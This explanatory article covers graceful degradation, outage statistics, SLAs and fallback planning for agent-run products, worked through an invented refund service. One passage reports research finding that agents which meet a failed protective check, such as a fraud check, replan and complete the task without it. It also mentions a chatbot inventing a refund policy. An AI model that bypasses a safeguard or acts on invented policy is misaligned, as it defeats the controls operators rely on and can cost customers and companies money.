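# Graceful degradation and manual fallback for products built entirely around AI agents

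## What it means for a product to depend entirely on AI agents

Graceful degradation is a system's ability to keep doing its most important work, perhaps slowly or only in part, after a component fails. Manual fallback means that people take over a job a machine normally does. The AWS article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* gives the example of airport staff writing flight information on whiteboards when the display boards fail. The whiteboards are hard to read and soon out of date, and staff sometimes copy a gate number incorrectly, but passengers still find their gates.

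Some companies now run services in which AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks, do all the central work. These companies face a harder version of the airport's problem. Airport staff know what a departure list should contain and where to find the times, but a company that has run on agents since its first day may employ nobody who has done the work by hand and may own no older software that could do it.

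### How an agent works and where its model runs

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take a range of actions at its own discretion. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as a language model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as one that looks up an order, sends an email or makes a payment. In February 2026 NIST noted that agents could already work for hours on their own, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods.

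Most companies that build agents do not own the model. They rent it from a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs the model on its own servers. The provider sells access through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another over the network. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the exchange for tools that the renting company has written itself:

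1. The product's code sends the provider the customer's message, along with a list of the available tools and the inputs that each one takes.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool, for example to look up a certain order.
3. The product's code runs the lookup, because the model cannot run anything itself.
4. The code sends the result back to the provider together with the conversation so far, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

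Every turn of this loop is a separate network call to the model provider. If an agent uses eight tools one after another to settle a case, the provider has to respond nine times, and an interruption can occur between any two of those responses, for example after a payment has gone out but before the agent has recorded it. The order database, the payment connection and the tools usually run outside the provider's systems, so they keep working when the model is unavailable. The product loses only the ability to choose the next step, but nothing else in an agent-run product can make that choice.

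Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. They warn that this creates potential single points of failure through price changes, outages and safety regressions, in which a new model version behaves less safely than the old one. Products from unrelated companies can therefore fail at the same time for the same reason.

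### Agent-only products

The Coder Cafe, a software engineering newsletter, calls a dependency hard if it is critical for the service to operate properly, and soft if it is not. Losing a hard dependency stops the product, while losing a soft one only makes it worse. The usual advice is to turn hard dependencies into soft ones wherever possible. AWS's *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* gives the example of an online shop whose landing page shows personal recommendations, popular products and the status of the customer's orders, each from a different system. If the recommendations fail, the shop should still show everything else.

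AI is a soft dependency in many products, meaning they still work without it. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper on putting small language models into a mobile app, describes a word game in which the model writes the hints. When the model fails, the game shows generic hints from templates. According to the paper, players can play the whole game even if the model never produces a successful response.

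A product can also need AI during development but not while it runs. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) matched a registry of AI outages against the activity of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new bots fell to about two thirds of the usual level, while bots already released kept trading as before. Wu also cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace even when it was down, presumably because they had learned from it. In both cases the outage does some harm, but customers still get served.

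An agent-only product relies on AI agents for its core work and has no other way to do it. It has no form that leads to a finished result, no fixed rules that could decide a case, and no staff who could complete one. One test is whether any customer could still get what they came for if the model were unavailable. A web page that accepts and stores requests is not enough, because nobody acts on them until the model returns.

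Few products are likely to fit the definition perfectly, but Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, comes close. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a network of agents that runs three small digital businesses, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. The owner is a safeguard against bad decisions but not necessarily a fallback. If the agents stop, the owner has no prepared work to approve and may not know how to prepare it.

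### An invented example: the refund service

The following example is invented and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. An online service settles refund claims. Its agents read each customer's complaint, look up the order, decide whether a refund is due and pay it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cases arriving | 100 an hour |
| Urgent cases among them | 9 an hour |
| Most that the agents can process | 150 an hour |
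| Cases that one trained person can handle | 3 an hour |
| Trained people on call | 4 |

An urgent case might be a duplicate charge that has left a customer unable to pay the rent. On a normal day the agents can handle 50 more cases an hour than arrive, which lets them catch up when they fall behind. The four people together can handle 4 × 3 = 12 cases an hour, enough for the nine urgent ones if something other than the agents can pick those nine out of the hundred. Keeping up with all the arrivals by hand would take 34 people working at once.

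The service is not strictly agent-only, because the four people can be called in. But they have other jobs and come only when called, and 88 of every 100 cases cannot be handled without the agents.

### Three ways to lose the agent

An outage makes the model unavailable for minutes or hours. Outages are routine. Wu's registry lists 709 disruptions of between one hour and 24 hours at 17 model providers from January 2025 to October 2026. The provider will repair the fault, and the company renting the model can do little to speed up the repair. In the meantime, the company can send its requests elsewhere, do less, and make sure that no case gets lost or paid twice. Most of the refund service's customers will not mind much if an answer comes in the evening instead of at noon, but the nine urgent customers each hour will.

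When a provider withdraws a model, the model is gone for good, usually after some notice. A company can keep an old copy of an ordinary software library for as long as it likes, but it cannot keep a model that runs on somebody else's servers. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, points out that every request fails from the shutdown date onward. Notice periods in the study run from two weeks to a year. Waiting will not bring the model back, and four people on call cannot keep a service of this size running indefinitely. The company needs a planned project to choose a replacement, test it on real refund cases and switch to it before the shutdown date. Kim searched the public code of open-source applications and estimated that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown. Only about 40% of those late migrations were clearly repairs to something broken, so the 82% figure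 somewhat overstates the damage, but it does suggest that notice alone is not enough to get migrations done on time.

Misbehaviour is a different kind of loss because the model still responds on time and the error rate looks normal, but the company can no longer trust the results. A security executive recalled to Fortune that Air Canada's chatbot gave customers details of a refund policy that did not exist. An agent with a payment tool could do more than misinform customers. It could act on the invented policy, and at the refund service it could do so up to 100 times an hour until somebody noticed.

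The fault can also be mundane. Stanciuc reports that during a routine website update at one of Skyfall's businesses, two agents kept passing the job back and forth because neither accepted it and one lacked the access to make the change. No server had failed, so a recovery plan triggered by the provider's error messages would never have started.

When an agent misbehaves, the company has to stop it and find out which finished cases were wrong. Sending the work to a second provider may not help, because the fault may lie in the company's own instructions or data, which the second model would also receive. A measure that helps with one kind of failure can do harm in another. Automatic retries, for example, will often keep a product working through a brief outage, but retrying a wrong payment may produce a second wrong payment.

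### Switching, reducing and stopping

Failover means performing the same function with another copy or another supplier. For example, when a call to OpenAI fails, Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, resends the request to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Fallback means getting the result by a different and usually worse method, as the airport does with its whiteboards. At the refund service, the four people on call are a fallback, and so is a fixed rule that pays any claim below a certain amount.

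In practice, failover and fallback differ in how often the alternative runs. Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks inside their own systems, largely because code that runs only in emergencies tends to fail when it is needed. If a fallback is unavoidable, AWS recommends running it continuously alongside the main method, which makes it failover. By this standard, a second provider's model counts as failover only if it already handles a share of live cases, so a contract and an untested connection are not enough.

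A degraded mode is a defined state in which the product does less by design and notifies its users. NIST's glossary defines a nearly equivalent term, *fail soft*, as the selective termination of affected, non-essential functions when a failure occurs. In a degraded mode, the refund service might accept every claim, settle only the urgent ones, and tell the other customers that their answers will be late. A service that slows down until requests time out is not in a degraded mode, because nobody designed it to do that and its customers cannot tell whether their claims have arrived.

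Sometimes the right response to a failure is to stop. NIST's *fail safe* glossary entry defines failing safe as terminating a system's functions in a way that prevents damage to specified resources, which may be data, property or life. A system that fails open instead keeps working although a protective check has failed. For example, the refund service checks each claim for fraud. If the checking system does not respond, a service that fails safe holds the claim without paying, while one that fails open pays the refund unchecked.

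For payments, the usual advice strongly favours stopping. AWS suggests that when a payment system cannot be both available and consistent, consistency may matter more, so that every transaction either completes in full or has no effect. *New risk category on the OWASP Top Ten*, the training company Secure Code Warrior's summary of a well-known list of software security risks, recommends undoing the whole transaction after an error partway through and starting again.

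Agents make this harder to guarantee, because an agent can fail open without being programmed to. It receives the error from the failed check, plans again, and may find a way to reach its goal without the check. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found that in 78% of the experimental cases where agents dropped a protection after a fault, they still completed the task. A company that tracks only completed tasks would therefore count most of these cases as successes.

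NIST's definition refers to "specified" resources, so the company has to decide which resources to protect. If it chooses its own money, holding every payment is safe. But holding a payment harms a customer who needs it to pay the rent, so a service that fails safe for the other 91 cases in the hour may need another arrangement for the nine urgent ones.

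## Estimating how often the model service will fail

Availability is the fraction of time a service works. A year has 8,760 hours, so each percentage point of lost availability adds 87.6 hours of downtime per year.

| Availability | Time lost in a year | Time lost in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 438 hours | 36 hours |
| 99% | 87.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 43.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
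| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4 minutes |

If a product has several hard dependencies and they fail independently, their availabilities multiply. Suppose the refund service's model is up 99.5% of the time, and its order database and payment connection are each up 99.9% of the time. The service can then be up at most 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.3% of the time, which means at least 61 hours of downtime a year.

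To plan for disruptions, a company needs to know how often they start and how long they last, as well as the total downtime. Ten hours lost in a single night and ten hours lost in sixty ten-minute interruptions give the same availability, but customers may not notice the short interruptions.

### The public record of outages

Earlier studies of AI outages relied on one or two providers. Wu collected 8,189 reports about 30 providers for the AI Incident and Disruption Archive (AIDA), published in November 2026. The reports came from official status pages, engineers' postmortems, archived web pages, outage trackers, news sites and forums. Many described the same event. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, opened 35 hourly tickets during one outage on 10 July 2026. Wu merged reports that matched in time and in the component affected, which left 5,868 incidents. Where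 sources disagreed, Wu gave precedence to official status pages.

Of these incidents, 3,085 occurred at the 17 companies that train and serve their own models. Of those, 709 affected services for developers, such as the API, and lasted between one and 24 hours. These are the disruptions mentioned earlier, and they total 2,586.5 hours. The last two columns below come from dividing by the roughly 16,000 hours the registry covers.

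| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length | Share of all hours | One starts every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838.2 | 2.8 hours | 5.2% | 53 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887.0 | 5.1 hours | 5.5% | 91 hours |
| xAI | 61 | 234.4 | 3.8 hours | 1.5% | 262 hours |
| Moonshot | 60 | 180.2 | 3.0 hours | 1.1% | 266 hours |
| Google | 37 | 217.7 | 5.9 hours | 1.4% | 432 hours |

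The table is a poor basis for ranking providers, because one that posts every small fault looks worse than one that posts only the large ones. The registry holds 727 incidents of all kinds for Anthropic but only 97 for Google. Some of that gap may be due to reliability, and some is probably due to reporting. The table also includes a little double counting. When Wu merged overlapping or adjacent disruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI for another part of the study, 404 episodes remained, compared with 478 in the table.

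Comparing Anthropic and OpenAI is still useful because their total disruption times are close, but Anthropic's disruptions were more frequent and shorter. Frequent short disruptions mostly affect agents in the middle of long tasks, while rare long ones mostly affect customers who cannot wait.

The registry contains much less information about causes, since 95% of the providers' status reports don't give one. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud service that the provider itself depended on, 20% from a new deployment or a changed setting, 19% from too much demand, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing. If causes are given for the 709 disruptions as rarely as in the reports overall, these percentages are based on about 35 cases, and a single case changes them by nearly three points. They show which causes are possible but are too imprecise to support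 a forecast. The dependence on cloud services also matters for choosing a backup, because two providers may use the same cloud.

### Disrupted hours are not the same as downtime

Anthropic and OpenAI had a disruption open in roughly 5% of all hours, which would come to more than 450 hours over a year. A product that depends on either provider would probably lose less time than that, because providers open an incident even when only some users are affected. Often the error rate has risen on one model, and most requests still succeed.

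An incident's logged duration can greatly overstate how long the model service was failing. The tracking site IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) gives a duration of 164 hours and 37 minutes and lists the Claude API among the affected services. For most of that week, the open problem was that the Claude add-in was missing from Excel, Word and PowerPoint on Mac for people who signed in with a personal Microsoft account. Anthropic stated that Claude's core functions were unaffected. Two other faults that week raised error rates on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic deployed fixes eight and six minutes after its first notices. Using the logged duration in a plan would count almost seven days of outage, when API customers had seen perhaps a quarter of an hour of raised error rates.

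Wu's 24-hour limit would exclude an incident like this from the 709, but not a two-hour fault in a model that the refund service never calls.

The providers' own uptime percentages imply far less disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the Claude API's uptime at around 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and rates this as substandard for business software. Anthropic's status page (2026) gave 99.17% for the 90 days to 10 June and 99.46% by 26 August. The August figure means less than 12 lost hours in 90 days, compared with about 113 disrupted hours at AIDA's average rate.

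Part of the difference comes from how status pages calculate uptime. Anthropic's page runs on Statuspage, a product of the software company Atlassian. According to Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, the calculation is:

downtime = minutes of major outage + 0.3 × minutes of partial outage

Degraded performance does not count as downtime. An incident counts only if the company marks a component as partly or fully out, and the company can edit the record later. GitHub, which uses the same weights, gives the example of a one-hour partial outage that counts as 18 minutes. The 0.3 weight for partial outages is a convention that Statuspage's customers cannot change. It may be fair as an average over all users, but a customer whose requests all failed during that hour lost the whole hour. Some other status-page software counts partial outages in full, so two providers' uptime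 percentages may not be comparable.

The weighting cannot explain the whole gap. If every disrupted hour at Anthropic had been a partial outage, the formula would give 5.2% × 0.3 = 1.6% downtime, about three times the 0.54% behind the August figure. The figures also cover different periods, and the rest of the gap probably comes from slow responses, faults in developer tools other than the API, and incidents that stayed open after most requests had recovered.

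Counting incidents by hand over a short period gives a result in between. Anthropic's incident log for 3 to 16 November 2026 lists four incidents that affected requests to the models, lasting about 14 minutes, 4 minutes, 2 hours 24 minutes, and 73 minutes. They total 3.9 hours out of 336, or 1.2%, and some requests still succeeded during those hours. Two weeks is too short for a forecast, but anyone can repeat the count over a longer period and leave out the models and features their product does not use.

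The same log contains a failure that does not show up in model uptime. For more than 24 hours on 12 and 13 November, the tools that connect Claude to Microsoft's email, calendar and search returned errors for many requests because Microsoft's service had failed. The model kept running, but an agent that works through email would have been largely useless for a day, so the estimate has to include every outside service that the agent's tools call.

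### Long tasks meet more disruptions

If a short request fails, the product can send it again. An agent that works for hours is more likely to run into a failure, and it can lose more unfinished work when that happens.

If disruptions start at random with an average gap of *m* hours, the chance that at least one starts during a run of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/m), where e is about 2.718. With Anthropic's average gap of 53 hours, the chance for an eight-hour run is 1 − e^(−8/53), or 14%. Dividing 8 by 53 gives 15%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts runs in which two disruptions start.

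| Length of run | One disruption every 53 hours | One disruption every 91 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 8% |
| 24 hours | 36% | 23% |

These figures leave out disruptions already under way when the run begins. At Anthropic, including them adds a chance of about 5% and raises the total for an eight-hour run to a little over 18%. A company can avoid most of this extra risk by checking the service before starting a long task.

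A run that meets a disruption may still succeed, because the disruption may affect a different model or a retry may work. Disruptions also do not start quite at random. If they cluster when demand is highest or when engineers release changes, the risk is higher than the table shows for runs during those hours and lower for runs at night.

If each refund case takes six minutes, about ten of the 100 that arrive in an hour are open at any moment. A sudden outage would interrupt all ten, perhaps one or two of them after the refund was paid but before it was recorded.

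A partial outage can also cause a much larger share of an agent's cases to fail than the share of requests that fail, because one case may need many model responses. If a case needs nine responses and 5% of requests fail, the chance that all nine succeed without retries is 0.95^9, or 63%, so more than a third of cases fail. Retrying each failed request once reduces this to about 2% if the second attempt fails independently of the first. In a real overload, the two attempts are often not independent, because the retry reaches the same overloaded servers.

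### What goes wrong inside a provider

Status pages rarely explain a failure, but two groups of researchers have worked from Microsoft's internal incident records. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs models such as Meta's Llama. They sorted the incidents by cause:

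- 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and produces its answers. Timeouts made up about 40% of this group and exhausted resources such as memory another 29%.
- 20% were infrastructure failures, such as faulty machines or badly configured deployments.
- 16% were errors in a model's configuration, mostly in the headers that accompany each request.
- 4% were operational failures, such as misconfigured alerts or problems during a release.

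About 96% of the incidents affected a single endpoint, the network address where one deployed model receives requests, so the provider's other models were usually still available to customers.

Engineers took no action or only watched in 48% of the incidents, typically because the fault cleared up by itself. They wrote an urgent code or configuration change in 28%, added capacity in 10%, restarted machines in 9% and rerouted traffic in about 4%. Restarting and rerouting shortened incidents, while urgent changes took longest because they needed testing first. Ranganathan and colleagues also report that the platform tried to prevent timeouts on long requests by keeping connections active, for example by streaming the answer piece by piece. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The researchers think this drop suggests the measure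 helped but doesn't prove it.

Microsoft's recovery times look much longer than AIDA's averages of three to five hours. In April 2025, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and in May, more than about 49. But Microsoft measures from the start of a fault until engineers have dealt with it, and customers may have noticed little for much of that time. AIDA leaves out incidents longer than a day. Both sources suggest that long outages happen, and a company that plans only for the average outage will be unprepared for them.

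The other study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), covers a longer and earlier period, from June 2020 to February 2024. Its records include incidents from the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The study draws general statistics from hundreds of thousands of incidents and examines a smaller set of severe ones in detail. It doesn't give exact counts or times because company policy prevented their publication.

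About half of the severe incidents (49.8%) showed up as degraded performance and 35.7% as failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned a bad answer without reporting an error. Some models produced poor text from simple prompts, and some content filters blocked harmless requests or let harmful ones through. Faulty graphics processors could also turn answers into gibberish. Uptime percentages don't include these failures, so a customer who watched only for errors would have missed about one severe incident in seven.

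Silent failures may also help explain why people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% at Microsoft's other cloud services. Mitigation took about 70% longer on average than at the other services (1.12 against 0.65, in undisclosed time units). Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to immature monitoring, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Monitoring has probably improved since early 2024. In the later Microsoft study, automatic systems caught 74% of incidents, although the two samples are too different to compare directly.

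Engineers improvised a fix in 22.4% of the severe incidents, 19.7% ended without intervention, and in 15.2% the engineers went back to an earlier version or setting. Only 7.6% ended with new code. Since many faults pass without a repair, a company that rents the model has reason to wait and retry for a short time, but not indefinitely. It usually cannot tell at the start whether a fault will pass without a repair.

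### What providers promise and what they pay

A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract in which a provider promises a level of service and states what the customer receives if the provider misses it. The large providers' terms differ considerably.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, promises 99.5% monthly uptime for most models and 95% for some that Google lists separately. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers a 99.9% uptime SLA for requests sent in a faster, more expensive mode, but no speed guarantee for the GPT-6 models. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes ordinary API access as "best-effort availability", with no percentage. Anthropic's Priority Tier has a 99.5% uptime target, but the company no longer sells it, and existing contracts do not cover several of the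 newest models.

| Provider and service | Uptime promised or targeted | Loss allowed in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Gemini | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Google Cloud, listed exceptions | 95% | 36 hours |
| OpenAI, Fast mode | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| Anthropic, standard access | No figure | No limit |
| Anthropic, Priority Tier (no longer sold) | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |

Large customers can also pay for capacity in advance. OpenAI's Scale Tier, which covers older models for enterprise customers, has the same 99.9% SLA. For newer models, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers capacity that remains available when demand peaks. Reserved capacity protects a product against overload, but not against a software fault that stops the model.

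The meaning of a promised uptime percentage depends on how the provider defines downtime. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests fail with a server error for at least five minutes in a row. If the error rate were exactly 5%, Google would record no downtime, but the nine-step refund case would fail more than a third of the time without retries. Google also excludes errors caused by quotas and requests that the customer's software cancelled too early.

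The payments are small compared with what an outage can cost. Google credits 10% of the month's bill for the service if uptime falls below 99.5%, 25% below 99% and 50% below 95%. The customer has to claim within 30 days and supply logs that show when the downtime occurred. The credit is the only remedy under the agreement. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, eligible enterprise contracts may provide credits for missed speed targets.

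Suppose the refund service pays Google $10,000 a month and loses the model completely for eight hours. Uptime for a 30-day month falls to 98.9%, and Google owes a credit of $2,500 towards future use. During the outage, 800 cases arrive, 72 of them urgent. The credit is based on the model bill, so it would be the same even if all those customers left. An SLA is therefore useful mainly as a sign of what the provider is willing to commit to, and a company should not treat it as insurance.

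### An estimate for the refund service

Once a product has been running for a few months, its own logs give a better estimate of the failure rate than any public figure. OpenAI warns that its published availability is an aggregate across all customer tiers, models and error types, and that individual customers' availability may differ. The refund service should record the time, model, response time and error code of every request, and whether the case was finished on time. These logs would also support a claim for credits.

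Before launch, a team can estimate downtime from public figures. The uptime Anthropic published in 2026 suggests that the model would be down 0.5% to 1% of the time. The refund service receives 876,000 cases a year, so about 4,400 to 8,800 would arrive during outages, including roughly 400 to 800 urgent ones. AIDA's 5% would mean almost 44,000 cases. This is a reasonable upper limit for ordinary outages because it counts every disrupted hour as a complete outage.

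The number of separate events matters as much for staffing and design. At AIDA's rate for Anthropic, the service would be disrupted for an hour or more about 166 times a year, or roughly three times a week. Most disruptions would probably slow it down without stopping it. A complete stop of average length, 2.8 hours, would leave 280 cases waiting, 25 of them urgent. With spare capacity of 50 cases an hour, the agents would clear them in under six hours. A full-day outage would leave 2,400 cases waiting, 216 of them urgent, and the agents would need two more days to catch up.

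## Deciding what each function should do when the agent is unavailable

A three-hour outage at the refund service can be a nuisance or an emergency, depending on what the customer is waiting for. The company therefore has to plan separately for each function, meaning each thing the product does for somebody, such as paying a claim or reporting its status.

AWS calls this "as much a business discussion as a technical one", because somebody has to choose which requirement to give up when the product cannot meet them all. The most detailed method for making that choice comes from two British financial regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Their rules bind only financial firms, but any company can use the method, which fits an agent-only product with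 small changes:

1. List the product's functions and what each one needs in order to run.
2. Ask whom a delay would harm, and how soon.
3. Set an impact tolerance for each function, meaning the longest disruption that is acceptable before serious harm follows.
4. Choose one of four responses: stop, queue, reduce, or continue by another path.

### Functions, harm and tolerance

The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* prohibits a firm from bundling several services into one. "Handling refunds" would be too broad an entry, since it would give a customer who cannot pay the rent the same priority as one returning shoes. The firm must also document the people, technology and information behind each service. For an agent-only product, this may reveal functions that go through the agent without needing it. For example, a customer who asks whether a claim has been paid needs only one field from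 the case database.

Some entries on the list are internal steps that customers don't see. The PRA gives the example of a trade that needs clearance from the firm's risk department. The clearance counts as part of the trading service because the trade cannot go ahead without it. In the same way, a fraud check is part of paying refunds.

The FCA has firms judge the harm from a delay by considering how many customers there are, how vulnerable they are, how urgently they need the service and whether they could get it elsewhere. The refund service's customers cannot go elsewhere, because no other company will pay their claims. Financial Reporter's *FCA issues final set of rules to improve operational resilience* reports that the regulator considers harm intolerable if customers cannot easily recover from it. Customers can easily recover from a late refund for shoes, but they may not easily recover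 from a missed rent payment. The harm from a wrong result also matters, since some functions can tolerate hours of delay but not one bad payment.

The PRA suggests setting the tolerance by imagining the service being down for a given time, judging the harm, and then lengthening the time until the harm becomes serious. Firms should assume that the disruption has happened and ignore its cause and probability. Failure rates still matter for deciding how much to spend on protection, but the cause of an outage doesn't change how soon it harms people. The tolerance must also hold at peak times. At the refund service, the four people on call would start to fall behind if the number of urgent cases rose by more than a third.

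A tolerance can combine time with volume, for example by specifying that capacity may not stay below half of normal for more than two hours. The PRA applies the tolerance to a single disruption and doesn't account for frequency. That suits a bank with rare outages better than a product that is disrupted three times a week. With an eight-hour tolerance, such a product could be down for 24 hours every week without a breach, so it also needs a limit on total downtime.

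### The four responses

| Response | What the product does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Refuses to act until the missing part returns | A wrong action would do more harm than a delay |
| Queue | Saves the request and does the work later | Customers can wait longer than the outage is likely to last |
| Reduce | Does a smaller or simpler part of the job now | Part of the result is useful and does not need the agent |
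| Continue by another path | Gets the result from people, another model or fixed rules | Customers cannot wait, and a partial result would not help them |

Failover and fallback both keep a function going by another path. This is usually the most expensive response, because somebody has to keep the other path working all year, while a queue needs little more than storage and spare capacity to clear it afterwards. It makes sense to consider the cheaper responses first and pay for another path only where the tolerance requires it.

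Each response also needs a time limit. A queue works well for a three-hour outage but not when a model is withdrawn. The plan should state when a queued function moves to another response and who makes that decision.

For the refund service, the choices might look like this. The tolerances are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Function | Tolerance | Response if its usual method fails |
|---|---|---|
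| Urgent cases | 4 hours | Continue by another path: the four people on call |
| Ordinary cases | 24 hours | Queue |
| Status enquiries | 1 hour | Reduce: show the stored status without the agent's summary |
| Fraud checks | Same as the payment they protect | Stop payments |

**Urgent cases.** An average outage lasts 2.8 hours, which is within the four-hour tolerance, so the company does not have to call people in as soon as the model fails. It could wait an hour to see whether the model recovers. If the four people then needed another hour to start, the first urgent customer would have an answer after about two hours and 20 minutes. If the company waited three hours before calling them, that customer would wait about four hours and 20 minutes, which is over the tolerance.

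The harder problem is finding the urgent cases without the agents that normally read the complaints. The claim form could ask, for example, whether the charge has left the customer unable to pay for housing, food or medicine. But customers who want their money sooner have a reason to say yes even when it hasn't, and the four people can handle only three wrongly marked cases an hour on top of the nine real ones.

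A queue works for ordinary cases as long as the agents take the oldest cases first once the model is back. After a 24-hour outage, the longest wait would be about 24 hours. If the agents took new arrivals first, the oldest cases would wait through the outage and the two days of catching up, about 72 hours.

For status enquiries, an agent normally writes each customer a short summary of what has happened to the claim. If the model is down, an ordinary web page can show the stored status, such as "received" or "paid", and the time of the last change, but not the explanation.

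### Why a missing fraud check stops payment

Losing the fraud check can do more harm than losing the status summary, although both are failures of one component and a programmer could easily handle them with the same line of code: if there is no response, carry on. Only a reader uses the status summary, and the reader can see that it is missing. The fraud check controls a payment, which is hard to get back once sent, while a held payment can still go out an hour later.

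Paying claims without the check could become expensive, because fraud would rise once people discovered that the check was down. Suppose the average claim is $60 and 5% of claims are fraudulent. If that rate held, the service would pay 14 fraudulent claims over 2.8 hours, or $840. But the agents can process 150 cases an hour, so in the worst case, with every claim fraudulent, they could pay out about $25,000 in the same period.

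The PRA accepts in its guidance that continuing a service through a disruption can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when the firm cannot vouch for its data. It also treats a running service as outside tolerance if the service's integrity is insufficient. By that standard, a company cannot meet its four-hour tolerance for urgent refunds by paying them unchecked.

The agents can still read claims and prepare decisions while payments are on hold. For urgent cases, the people on call could check for fraud by hand, but if this added 20 minutes to each case, the four of them would handle six cases an hour instead of 12, fewer than the nine that arrive. The company could also choose to advance urgent customers a small sum without a fraud check, with a cap on both the amount and the number of advances. At $100 each and nine an hour, it would lose at most $900 an hour, whereas a payment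 system that fails open by accident has no known limit on losses.

Other components fall between these two cases. When a monitoring service is down, AWS usually advises continuing normal business, but it notes that some uses require complete audit records. The refund service can run without its response-time charts for a few hours, but it should not pay anyone while it cannot record payments, because it could pay the same claim twice.

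### What to tell customers

The FCA requires firms to give "clear, timely and relevant communications" during a disruption and expects them to plan beforehand how to reach customers, including those they have no direct line to. Customers of an agent-only product may only ever talk to the agent, so the company has to write the messages in advance and send them through a channel that does not use the model, such as email or a plain web page.

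What customers need to know depends on the response:

- If the function has stopped, they need to know that no payment will go out for now, that their claim is safe, and when to expect the next update.
- If the claim is in a queue, they need a reference number, a realistic time for the answer and a way to report that the case is urgent. Without a receipt, many will submit the same claim again.
- If the service is reduced, they need to know what is missing and how old the displayed information is.
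- If a person has taken over, they need to know whether the answer will take longer and whether they have to send anything again.

Hiding the problem by letting a weaker model or a simple rule answer in the usual chat window can do more harm than an error page. A customer who sees that the service is down can wait, telephone or borrow money for the rent, but one who receives a confident wrong refusal will probably do none of these, and the company has no reason to look for a fault. Chen and colleagues found in Microsoft's records that bad answers without an error message made up about one in seven severe incidents.

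Wrong decisions can also take more work to repair than a complete outage. Suppose a fault makes one refund decision in ten wrong for two days before anyone notices. By then the service has decided 4,800 cases, and about 480 are wrong, but nobody knows which. Checking them all by hand at three an hour would take 1,600 hours, or 400 hours for each of the four people, unless the company found a way to narrow the search. A complete outage of the same length would leave 4,800 cases waiting, but the agents could clear them in four days, and no customer would have received a wrong decision.

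This argument rests on reasoning and on the regulators' judgement, since no study seems to compare the two kinds of failure directly. Silence becomes dangerous when customers act on the result and cannot see that its quality has dropped. The word game that replaces AI-written hints with generic ones does not need to warn its players, because nobody makes a decision based on a hint. A reduced service can also be better than none. The FCA allows firms to resume a degraded service if the benefits to customers and markets outweigh the drawbacks of staying closed until everything works.

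### What law and standards require

The broadest official statement in favour of a human alternative is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. One of its five principles is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate, and to reach a person if the system fails. The Blueprint was never binding, and the administration that issued it left office in January 2025. The rules and standards below are narrower, and none of them requires a company to keep people who can do an agent's work.

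The UK's operational resilience rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances in a "severe but plausible" disruption. The rules cover banks and insurers and, as Blythe, Phythian-Adams and colleagues note in *UK Operational Resilience rules*, electronic money and payment institutions. The PRA expects firms to stay within their tolerances whether or not they rely on outside suppliers, so a bank whose claims agent stops working remains responsible even if the model provider is at fault. Each firm sets its own tolerances, subject to its board's approval, and decides how to stay within them. The FCA expects to hear of any breach. The PRA does allow that rapid technological change may be a reason for missing a tolerance, because improvements take time.

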